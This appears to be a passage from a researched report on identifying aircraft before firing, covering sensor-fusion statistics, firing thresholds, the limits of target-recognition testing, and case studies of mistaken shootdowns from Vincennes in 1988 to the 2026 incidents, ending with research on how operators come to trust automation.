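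A mediocre check of a different kind can therefore be more useful than an excellent one of the same kind. Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, a study for the Pentagon by the Institute for Defense Analyses, assigned invented error rates to several means of identification. In his figures, visual observation correctly identified half of hostile aircraft and mistook a tenth of friendly ones for hostile, a ratio of only 5. If that check is added to the sensor in the example and their errors are independent, 71 per cent of the objects that both label hostile are hostile, compared with 50 per cent when the second check is the accurate sensor that repeats false alarms. However, half of the hostile objects escape because the observer cannot confirm them.

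This is the main statistical reason for rules to require visual identification, or some other new kind of evidence, instead of another radar reading. Visual identification helps less if the pilot already expects to find an enemy, as at Barking Creek.

Ralston also compared a set of four sensors with a set of seven, none of them outstanding. When each set correctly labelled half of the hostile aircraft, the four sensors mislabelled about 1 per cent of friendly aircraft as hostile and the seven about 0.2 per cent. The calculation assumed no correlation between the sensors, which Ralston warned may not hold for reports from a shared data network, because they can include earlier sightings by a similar sensor.

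### The firing threshold

How certain a crew should be before firing depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let P be the probability that the object is hostile, Cw the cost of hitting an object that is not hostile, and Cm the cost of sparing one that is. If the crew fires, the expected cost is (1 − P) × Cw. If it holds fire, the expected cost is P × Cm. Firing is the cheaper choice when

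P > Cw / (Cw + Cm)

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If hitting a harmless object is 20 times as bad as sparing a hostile one, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95 per cent. If it is a third as bad, the threshold is 25 per cent. The crew should then sometimes fire at an object that is probably harmless, because sparing a hostile one would be three times as bad. Elkan, who derived a general form of this threshold, gave the example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

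In the example with 5 hostile objects, an object that one sensor labels hostile has a 33 per cent probability of being hostile. That is above a firing threshold of 25 per cent but far below one of 95 per cent. Two independent hostile labels raise the probability to 98 per cent, which is above both thresholds.

The share of tracks that are hostile and the harm done by each kind of error usually change together between peace and war. In peacetime hostile aircraft are rare, and firing by mistake could kill airline passengers or start a conflict, while a lone intruder may do no damage. In a major war or a missile attack, many more of the tracks are hostile, and each one spared may destroy a base or a block of flats. Rules therefore tighten in peacetime and loosen in war even if the sensors stay the same.

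The value of another check also depends on how many of the objects are hostile. If 5 in 1,000 are hostile, requiring a second independent sensor to agree saves about 9.9 harmless objects on average and lets 0.05 hostile ones escape. If 500 in 1,000 are hostile, it saves about 5 harmless objects and lets about 5 hostile ones escape. If letting a hostile object escape is three times as bad as hitting a harmless one, the extra check does more harm than good when 500 are hostile, even if it takes no time.

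The harm from wrongly holding fire also depends on what the force is defending. *Who Goes There*, the 1993 congressional report that includes *Avoiding Fratricide*, contrasts an aircraft carrier with the planned defence of NATO territory during the Cold War. One attacker that reaches a carrier can disable it, so in hostilities the US Navy treated an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it could show that it was friendly or at least not threatening. Over NATO territory, an intruder that passed one layer of fighters would meet missiles, more fighters and then local defences around the most valuable sites. Letting it through the outer layer was much less dangerous, so the fighters assumed that an unknown aircraft might be friendly until they had positive evidence that it was hostile.

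Ralston applied the same reasoning to a full set of sensors. Four sensors, each with two or three possible readings, produce 54 combinations of readings and about 10^16 possible rules for which combinations count as hostile. Only 55 of those rules are worth considering, because the planner can rank the combinations from the strongest evidence of a hostile aircraft to the weakest and then decide how far down the list to go. The ranking depends only on how well the sensors perform, while the cut-off depends only on the base rate and how serious each kind of mistake would be. A better sensor can therefore put more hostile aircraft above the cut-off, but a commander cannot use its test results to decide where the cut-off should be.

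Ralston's penalties for wrong labels meant that an aircraft had to be 90 per cent likely to be hostile before it was labelled "hostile". When 90 per cent of aircraft were friendly, the best rule gave that label to 13 per cent of hostile aircraft and 0.06 per cent of friendly ones. When 99 per cent were friendly, which Ralston thought possible after several days of a successful air campaign, the best rule was never to label anything hostile, because even if all four sensors indicated an enemy, the probability that the aircraft was hostile would be only about 73 per cent. When Ralston made half the aircraft hostile and raised the penalty for labelling an enemy as a friend, many more combinations of sensor readings justified the hostile label.

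### How much a clean test proves

All these results depend on knowing the sensor's error rate, and low error rates are hard to demonstrate. Suppose a sensor makes no mistakes in n independent trials. If its true error rate is e, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − e)^n. The highest error rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean record is the solution to

(1 − e)^n = 0.05

If a sensor makes no errors in n trials, the upper limit of its error rate, with 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/n for small error rates. A sensor that makes no errors in 300 trials might therefore still be wrong 1 per cent of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it makes fewer than 1 error in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an error, or about 4,700 if one error occurs.

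If 5 in every 1,000 objects are hostile, a single "hostile" label will be right 95 per cent of the time only if the sensor gives a false alarm on no more than about 1 harmless object in 3,800. Confirming that rate takes roughly 11,500 trials against harmless aircraft alone, all without a false alarm.

The trials must also be independent. Ten passes by one aircraft on one afternoon, at nearly the same height and angle, provide much less information than ten different aircraft on ten different days. Ralston doubted that anyone could fully measure the performance of identification sensors, because it changes with the target's distance, height and angle. He suggested relying on a panel of experts until better data existed, which would bring judgement back into a calculation meant to reduce it.

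### Changed conditions and deception

The 3/n rule applies only to the conditions the testers sampled. Recent studies of target-recognition software show how much performance can drop under other conditions. These studies mostly test how well research models, rather than fielded weapons, recognise ground vehicles, so their figures are not error rates for air defence.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested neural networks on images from synthetic aperture radar, which can image the ground through cloud and darkness. For more than 25 years, researchers have measured progress on MSTAR, a public set of such images showing ten types of military vehicle, and networks now score about 99 per cent on it. When Shaya trained and tested a network on MSTAR images with the vehicle blanked out, it still used the surrounding ground to identify the right type 73 per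 cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

A newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle had the same weakness. A network trained in two simple landscapes scored 96.8 per cent on other images from those landscapes, but 22.8 per cent on images from factories, cities and woodland. When Shaya gave the network only the vehicle part of each image, its score in the new places rose to 30.8 per cent, so the background explained only a small part of the loss. A larger model, first trained on about 180,000 radar images, scored only 16.8 per cent in the new places.

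With the amount of training data held constant, accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from the nearest angle in training. It averaged 57 per cent at a difference of 15 degrees, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. When the network had seen most vehicle types at the test angle but not a few others, it usually misidentified the others as a type it had seen at that angle. With a 45-degree gap, it identified 9 per cent of the missing types correctly, compared with 22.4 per cent when it had seen no types at the test angle. An air-defence system could make the same kind of mistake with an ally's new aircraft that is missing from its reference library.

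*ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper that introduced the newer collection, argues that results on MSTAR, which was recorded under ideal conditions, cannot show that the recognition problem is solved. Its own images are also limited, because the team recorded most of them at night, in light wind and without rain.

Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, found similar variation in footage from the war in Ukraine. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, they ran one general-purpose image classifier on vehicles from three public videos. It was right 81 per cent of the time on one video, 88 per cent on another and 45 per cent on the third, a difference they linked to video quality. The sample was only 289 images, but an average over the three videos would have hidden the poor result on the third. They also noted that nobody can test a vision system on every possible input. *Occlusion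 Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) adds that tests at a few fixed levels of obstruction, such as smoke or foliage, can miss the point where accuracy suddenly collapses.

Deception is harder to allow for than weather, because the enemy chooses the conditions and looks for those where the sensor does worst. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), also from TNO, trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles. It scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones, on a standard scale from 0 to 100 that combines finding a vehicle with naming its type. Most of the camouflaged vehicles were still plainly visible, and the detector's errors were mainly in telling similar types apart. Training it with computer-generated camouflage raised the score on camouflaged vehicles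 to 69.9, closing less than half of the gap. The generated images helped with foliage and netting but not with specialised multi-spectral camouflage, which the image generator could not reproduce well.

That camouflage was made for human eyes and ordinary sensors, but an opponent can also design patterns to fool the software. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes patterns that still worked when the researchers edited the vehicles into new locations, weather and seasons.

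Camouflage mostly causes a force to miss enemies. To make it fire on the innocent, an enemy has to make hostile and harmless objects look alike, for example by flying military aircraft along civil air routes. Deception can also defeat several checks at once, so checks that failed independently in tests may fail together in combat. For example, a pilot can switch off the radar and approach from an angle that hides the engine blades.

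### What the calculation leaves out

The threshold formula requires both costs to be on the same scale. Hitting a harmless aircraft may kill passengers, anger an ally or widen a war, while sparing a hostile one may lead to deaths on the ground or a lost battle. There is no exchange rate between these harms, and Ralston accepted that the costs would rest heavily on commanders' subjective judgement. Elkan pointed out that people also often measure costs from different starting points, treating one as an actual loss and another as a missed opportunity, and so count some harms twice or leave them out.

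Some lawyers reject the idea of a single threshold. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) used formulas to show how the factors in an attack decision affect one another, but they warned against treating these as mechanical calculations and declined to name a sufficient level of certainty. Formulas can still help locate a disagreement. If two officers accept the same 50 per cent estimate but disagree about firing, they must differ on how bad wrongly firing is compared with wrongly holding fire.

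Base rates are often unknown too. If an intelligence staff knows only that between 1 and 20 of every 1,000 objects are hostile, the chance that the example sensor's "hostile" label is right ranges from 9 to 67 per cent. In a country beside a war, such as Poland, the rate can also jump within an hour when a raid begins. *Who Goes There* found that gunners in training were much more likely to judge an aircraft hostile if the previous one had attacked them, which means they were instinctively revising their estimate of the base rate after a single aircraft.

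Analysts can also count the same evidence twice. If they take their base rate from objects that crossed the border at the speed of a cruise missile, the base rate already accounts for speed, so they cannot count speed again as a separate indication.

Finally, another check takes time, and moving closer to look gives up range and surprise. In the example with 5 hostile objects in 1,000 and a threshold of 95 per cent, a quick, independent second check is much better than never firing. By a rough estimate, it is no better than never firing if about three in five of the hostile objects reach their targets before the check is complete.

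Getting closer does not always make identification more accurate, either. *Who Goes There* reported that in US Army tank exercises, crews fired on their own side less often as the range shortened, but such mistakes became common again at very short range. Tanks met at that distance only in desperate, confused fights, where the stress outweighed the benefit of a better view.

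## Aircraft shot down by mistake, 1988 to 2026

Military crews have repeatedly shot down airliners and friendly aircraft that they mistook for enemies. Official inquiries into several of these shootdowns compared what the instruments recorded with what the crews believed, and often found large differences. The inquiries also examined the rules the crews were working under, so they provide some of the best evidence on whether a human check makes a weapon safer.

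### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. American warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq War, and the *Vincennes* was in a gunfight with Iranian small boats when the airliner took off.

The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, had unusually good evidence. The cruiser that shot down the airliner carried Aegis, a system that combines a powerful radar with computers that track many aircraft at once. The system's tapes recorded every track and every button the operators pressed.

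The tapes showed an ordinary flight. The Airbus A300 left Bandar Abbas, a shared military and civil airfield, 27 minutes late. It climbed steadily towards Dubai, a little over three miles from the centre line of a published air corridor 20 nautical miles wide. Its transponder sent a code in Mode III, the identification mode that civil aircraft use. When the ship fired its first missile, the airliner was 10 miles away at almost 13,000 feet, flying at about 385 knots and still climbing.

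The crew's belief that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving at them began with a single IFF reading. An operator selected the airliner as it took off and queried it with a separate IFF display, which did not follow the selected aircraft automatically. The display stayed set to the area near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. It picked up one reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and the operator announced a possible F-14. Fogarty thought the reply had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far.

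A sailor checked the airline timetable but overlooked the flight's listing. According to Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history by the director of the Navy's historical command, the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was late.

In the last minute a petty officer reported over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, although his console showed it climbing. Three others supported him, perhaps not independently. The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed the report on without checking his own console, and later said he had trusted people he knew to be reliable. The large screens Captain William Rogers was watching could not display altitude.

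Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are already sure of a situation unconsciously distort new information to fit it. Fogarty added that the petty officer might have read out distances that others heard as altitudes. Cox argues instead that the ship's computers had replaced the airliner's track number, 4474, with one assigned by the frigate *Sides*, and had reused 4474 for a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner.

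The timeline in the 1988 report gives Cox's account some support. It shows a *Vincennes* operator calling up track 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before the launch, when that contact was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 knots. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in which two aircraft carried the same track number at the same moment, but Cox describes a different kind.

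Several crew members also remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but Fogarty found from the tapes that the airliner was at that height only when it was falling, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* with missiles in May 1987, the United States revised its rules of engagement to stress that captains did not have to wait for an attack before firing. The crew of the *Vincennes* labelled an unidentified aircraft coming from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy" as soon as it crossed the coast. Rogers asked his superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, to agree to an engagement, and Less told him to warn the aircraft first. By Cox's count, the ship sent seven warnings on the military distress frequency, three on the international one and none on the frequencies of air traffic controllers. Rogers held his fire at 20 miles, against his adviser's request, because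 the ship had detected no fighter radar. He had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. No American fighter was close enough to identify it by sight.

Fogarty concluded that the engagement was within the rules. His superiors disagreed about how much the crew's errors had mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that without the F-14 label the contact would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and that the captain would have had to treat it the same way. An attacker could use a civil code and a civil air corridor as a disguise.

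If Crowe was right, accurate reports would not have saved the airliner, because the rules left it to the aircraft to prove that it was harmless. But David Carlson, captain of the *Sides*, which was about 18 miles away and under the same command, judged the contact to be an airliner even though his ship had a less capable radar. He had pointed a missile radar at it and seen no reaction, and he noted that it was climbing and had no fighter emissions. His decision was easier, since the aircraft was not heading for his ship. He assumed that the *Vincennes* had better information and did not transmit his own assessment. Aboard the *Vincennes*, too, somebody had called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers had raised a hand to acknowledge it.

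Fogarty recommended leaving the rules of engagement as they were and changing the equipment and training. He wanted altitude shown on the large screens, an IFF display that followed the selected aircraft, and exercises with some target drones flying like airliners. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Defense Secretary announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. Fogarty also wrote that visual identification was the only sure way to tell commercial aircraft from hostile ones, but that the United States had too few aircraft in the Gulf to provide it continuously. He proposed telling Iran that American ships would presume an aircraft harmless only above 25,000 feet. Central Command rejected the proposal and took up air safety through the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization.

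Governments' first accounts of such events can be unreliable. Crowe first told reporters that the aircraft was diving, outside its corridor and flying at more than 500 miles per hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these statements with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all three. According to Cox, the public version of the report also omitted the fact that the *Vincennes* had entered Iranian waters in pursuit of the boats.

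### Two Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The United States and its allies were enforcing a no-fly zone there against Iraq. The weather was clear, and the crew of a single E-3 radar aircraft (AWACS) was controlling both flights.

According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), the F-15s were supposed to enter the zone first that day and make sure it was clear of hostile aircraft before others arrived. But the Black Hawks, which carried supplies and passengers for the allied coordination centre, were already inside. The Independent reported that nobody had briefed the fighter pilots about them. The National Interest's *Tragedy* explains that the daily tasking order lacked the details of their flight, and that the E-3 controller did not supply those details.

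The lead F-15 found a slow, low contact on radar at 40 miles. The pilots queried it and did not get the IFF response they expected. Stars and Stripes (1994) reported that the helicopters' IFF was set for flying in Turkey rather than Iraq, but that the E-3 could still track them. Its crew therefore had information the fighter pilots lacked. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 77656* shows that the helicopter crews had reported their route by radio and an E-3 controller had acknowledged it. The F-15s reported to a different controller on a different frequency.

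The pilots then flew past the helicopters to make the visual check, mistook them for Iraq's Soviet-built Mi-24 "Hinds", and fired. They made this error even though the wingman commanded the squadron and had a disputed credit for shooting down an Mi-24 three years earlier. Both men had reason to expect an enemy because, as far as they knew, no friendly aircraft should have entered the zone before them.

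Permissive rules do not easily explain this case. Iraq was not allowed to fly there, so an attack would have been justified if the identification had been correct, and the crews did not fire on a radar reading alone. But the visual check depended on the pilots' expectations, which came from the same incomplete plan that had made the contact look suspicious.

According to GAO, the Air Force's investigation focused on command and control, including gaps in people's knowledge of procedures. Stars and Stripes reported that the E-3's mission crew commander had flown only one mission in the previous three months and was not qualified for duty. One official familiar with the inquiries counted more than 130 mistakes. General John Shalikashvili, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said there had been "a shocking number of instances" in which people had failed to do their jobs properly. According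 to the Los Angeles Times (1994), the military removed the American co-commander of the operation and the senior supervisor of the E-3 missions. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1998), testimony on the same investigation, listed one court-martial, which ended in acquittal, and letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling for ten other officers.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot crews who shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 saw them only as symbols on a screen. A Patriot battery's computer classifies each track from its speed, height and path, and the symbol shows the result.

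On 23 March 2003 a US Army battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base, killing the pilot and navigator. The radar had tracked the aircraft, but the computer had classified it as an incoming anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. British investigators thought the most likely reason was a power failure in the Tornado's IFF equipment. They also criticised the software's classification criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of those that Iraq might have had.

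The crew accepted the computer's classification of the Tornado. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the battery could reach the rest of the air-defence network only through a radio link to a neighbouring unit. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

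The British inquiry found that the crew had complied with the self-defence rules when they fired, but that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had wrongly classified as a missile.

Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the air-defence units mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. A warning from the earlier loss did not prevent this one, although the target and the classification were different.

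The Defense Science Board found that the IFF system had performed poorly and that batteries did not share a good enough picture of the airspace. It also thought that Patriot's operating procedures left the crews too little to decide, and recommended more human oversight and control. Crews had been present throughout, but their training encouraged automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong.

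### Ukraine International 752, 2020

Early on 8 January 2020 an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq, and its air defences were expecting retaliation. After three days of denials, Iran admitted responsibility.

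Iran's Civil Aviation Organization found in its final report, published in 2021, that the unit had moved its launcher, a Russian-made Tor with its own radar, without realigning it with north. The radar detected the airliner, but the misalignment put its direction off by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport but appeared to be approaching Tehran from the south-west.

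The operator mistook the aircraft for a hostile target. He tried to tell the coordination centre, but the message did not get through. Procedure required him to wait for an order before firing, but he fired without one and launched another missile about half a minute later.

The rule was therefore stricter than the one that governed the Patriot crews, and it would have protected the airliner if the operator had obeyed it. Iran had also left its civil airspace open that morning, relying on coordination between military and civil controllers to protect airliners. The report concluded that these layers of protection failed because nobody had anticipated such a misidentification.

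Iran was investigating its own armed forces, and its report covers how the radar came to be misaligned in much more detail than why the operator broke the procedure. In 2023 an Iranian military court sentenced ten people and gave the unit's commander the longest term. Canada, which lost 55 citizens, ran its own review and found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but held senior Iranian officials responsible for the conditions that allowed it. Canada also began the Safer Skies initiative, an international campaign to persuade governments to warn airlines about conflict zones and close dangerous airspace.

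### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s that were coming in to land on the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after both crew members had ejected. The other passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet. The Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, had just attacked the ships with drones and cruise missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for more drones or missiles. The Navy published its investigation, heavily redacted, a year later.

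Sensor faults played a larger part in the *Gettysburg* shootdown than on the *Vincennes*. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes intermittent failures of identification friend or foe (IFF) and repeated losses of Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble. Aegis software problems had impaired IFF on other warships too.

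But those other ships did not shoot down American jets, so the faults cannot be the whole explanation. According to The Washington Times (2025), a shift change in the cruiser's combat information centre, where the crew tracks and fights air threats, had brought in operators who did not know about the IFF malfunction. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that they believed both IFF and Link 16 were working and that all friendly aircraft had already landed. An unidentified contact closing on the carrier therefore looked to them like a missile. The report found "multiple data points" that should have shown them they were wrong.

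*Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (Task & Purpose, 2025) reported that investigators concluded watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. Soon after the launches, a lawyer on the group's staff noticed friendly markings on what the cruiser's crew had labelled a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Investigators found that the group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

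The public version of the report does not make clear exactly what the rules of engagement required. It calls the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) adds that crew members had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology and had not voiced concerns. Fogarty had judged the captain of the *Vincennes* "prudent" partly because he based his decision on what his crew told him, even though the ship's own data contradicted it.

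The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributed the shootdown to a lack of joint training and cohesion. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025, spent more than $55 million to correct Aegis faults and started 15 training initiatives. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group.

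### Kuwait and Hormuz, 2026

Investigators have not yet published findings on either of the friendly-fire incidents in the 2026 war with Iran. Three American F-15E fighters went down in Kuwait at about 7 a.m. on 2 March, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses", during a battle that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

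Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the matter who believed that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible for the losses. Air Data News described the damage as consistent with a missile from behind, but noted that neither Central Command nor Kuwait had confirmed the type of aircraft or weapon. If a fighter did fire, it matters a great deal whether its pilot looked at the F-15s first, but nobody has publicly said whether that happened.

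*Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports that three Iranian airmen told state television that their raid on an American camp in Kuwait had caused the confusion. Central Command did mention Iranian aircraft, but the men placed their raid on the second day of the war, and the F-15s were shot down on the third, Kuwaiti time. The men also had an interest in taking credit.

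On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 crashed near the coast of Oman, and its pilot ejected safely. According to Arab News' *Iran’s military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash*, Iran's military said the next day that another American F-16 had shot the jet down by mistake, and the Iranian news agency Mehr withdrew a claim that Iran had done so. On 6 December US Central Command issued a preliminary finding that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Slayton (2026) noted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet. The full investigation remains open, and Central Command has not said what the other crew's sensors showed or what rules that crew was following.

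### Four kinds of cause

Each of the five cases with published findings had several causes, which fall under sensor or software error, human misreading, failure to share data, and permissive rules.

| Case | Sensor or software | People | Data sharing | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Radar correct; IFF display easy to misuse | Took a climbing airliner for a diving fighter | *Sides* did not pass on its judgement | Unknown aircraft from Iran assumed hostile |
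| Black Hawks, 1994 | Helicopters' IFF on the wrong setting | Misidentified the helicopters by eye | E-3 crew did not warn the fighters | Little sign that loose rules were to blame |
| Tornado, 2003 | Missile criteria too broad; no IFF reply | Accepted the computer's label | Battery had poor links to the network | Allowed fire on the computer's label |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Radar misaligned | Took a departing airliner for an attacker | Message did not reach the centre | Required an order; the operator fired without one |
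| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | IFF and data-link faults | Took jets for cruise missiles | New watch unaware of the IFF fault | Details not public |

Every case in the table involved a failure to share data. Somebody outside the firing crew knew, or could easily have found out, that the aircraft was harmless or friendly: the captain of the *Sides*, the E-3 controllers, the airmen who had planned the Tornado's return, civil controllers in Tehran, and the carrier's staff. A radio message might have given the crew that knowledge, but a better radar on the firing unit would not have.

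Permissive rules mattered most in the *Vincennes* and Tornado cases, where a crew could follow its orders and still kill allies or civilians. They mattered much less in the Black Hawk and Flight 752 cases. Stricter rules would not have stopped the F-15 pilots from misidentifying the American helicopters, and the Iranian operator ignored the strict rule he already had.

Sensor error and human error overlap. To the operator, the Tor's misaligned radar was a sensor error, but a person had caused it by skipping a step. The IFF reading on the *Vincennes* was a real signal that an operator attributed to the wrong aircraft. An investigator can often use the same facts to blame either the machine or the crew.

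### Would a human check have prevented them?

People were involved in every one of these decisions, so human involvement alone is not a reliable safeguard. The crew of the *Vincennes* overrode correct data, whereas the Tornado's attackers and the Iranian operator accepted wrong data. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone.

These cases do not show that the machine should decide. Aegis did not identify the airliner as an airliner, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to recognise aircraft types. Someone would still have needed a rule about what to do with an unknown contact. In the Tornado case, removing the crew would have changed nothing, because they accepted the computer's identification.

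The human checks differed in how much the person could learn from them. The adviser on the *Vincennes* repeated a colleague's report without looking at his console, which would have contradicted it. The Patriot crew could query the target's IFF but otherwise had little to go on except the computer's own symbol. The F-15 pilots got new evidence by looking at the helicopters, but they interpreted it in light of a faulty plan. Carlson, on the *Sides*, did better by testing the contact with his radar and treating its lack of reaction as evidence against the report of an F-14.

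A closer look would probably have saved Flight 655, because a wide-bodied airliner in daylight does not look much like a fighter, but an American fighter would have had to be in the right place within about four minutes. Patriot crews had a minute, and the Tornado might have landed before another aircraft could reach it. The Iranian operator could have avoided his mistake without seeing the Boeing, by waiting for an answer, or somebody could have asked civil air traffic control what had just taken off.

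Challenging an aircraft by radio, the usual substitute for identifying it by sight, can also cause accidents. Less than a month before Flight 655 was shot down, the USS *Halyburton* repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as the ship directed and almost collided with another airliner.

Readers cannot tell from these cases how often human checks fail, because each case was recorded only after someone fired at the wrong aircraft. If visual checks stopped 99 of every 100 mistaken shots, investigators would study only the hundredth, and every case in their files would include a failed visual check. Successful checks usually go unreported. The *Sides* is an exception, but historians know what its captain thought only because another ship fired.

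Figures on harmless encounters are patchy. More than 1,700 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in a single week of July 1988, and the US Navy had been escorting tankers in the region since 1987. The inquiry did not record how many of those flights a warship had suspected and then let pass, so nobody can say how rare the *Vincennes*'s mistake was.

A list of mistaken shootdowns also leaves out deaths that result from holding fire. The crew of the USS *Stark* did not fire at the Iraqi aircraft that approached the ship in May 1987, and the aircraft's missiles killed 37 sailors. Fogarty named that attack among the things on Rogers's mind 14 months later.

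## How operators and commanders come to trust a machine

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 accepted a computer's label that was wrong. In 1988, the crew of the *Vincennes* disregarded consoles that correctly showed an airliner climbing. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, call trust calibrated when it matches how well a machine performs in the conditions at hand, and neither crew's trust did.

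### What people base their trust on

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described three ways people use automation badly. Misuse is relying on a machine so much that nobody notices when it fails. Disuse is neglecting a machine that could have helped, commonly because its alarm keeps going off falsely. This often happens because designers set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. When hostile objects are rare, even an accurate sensor can give mostly false alarms, and operators who learn to ignore it in quiet months may still be ignoring it when a raid begins and most of its warnings are true. Abuse is automating a task without considering what this leaves the operator to do, much as Patriot's procedures left its crews too little to decide.

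*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or another person will help achieve a goal when one is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is behavior, and it does not always match trust. An operator may trust a system but not have time to switch it on, or doubt a system but use it anyway because they have even less confidence in doing the task by hand.

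Lee and See wanted trust to be specific as well as calibrated, so that it varies with the function and the moment. A pilot with specific trust relies on the aircraft's cameras on a clear night but not in thick cloud, and trusts the radar to measure an object's speed but not to identify its nationality.

People decide how far to trust a machine based on its performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine has done, including how often it was right. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether its current use fits their intent. Trust based on more than one of these holds up better after a setback than trust based on only one.

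Crews have no experience with a new weapon, so they start from what manuals and instructors tell them. Lee and See described an experiment in which operators who had read what a controller was for trusted it highly from the start. Knowing how a system works can correct such trust. A Patriot crew that knew how broad the software's criteria for identifying missiles were would have had reason to question a "missile" label even if the system had never failed them.

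Appearance also affects trust, sometimes more than it should. In experiments with target-detection aids, people trusted the aid and followed its cues more when the images were realistic, and trusted it less when the images were degraded. Pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly if it came with detailed pictures. A clean symbol on an air-defence screen can also hide weak evidence. Lee and See advised designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, and to show operators the system's intermediate results and how its past performance had varied with the situation.

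### Failures and long success

Trust falls when a machine fails, but not all at once. In experiments that Lee had run with another colleague, people operated a simulated pasteurisation plant whose automatic controls sometimes developed faults. A first-order differential equation described how their trust changed. In its simplest form, such an equation is

dT/dt = (T* − T) / τ

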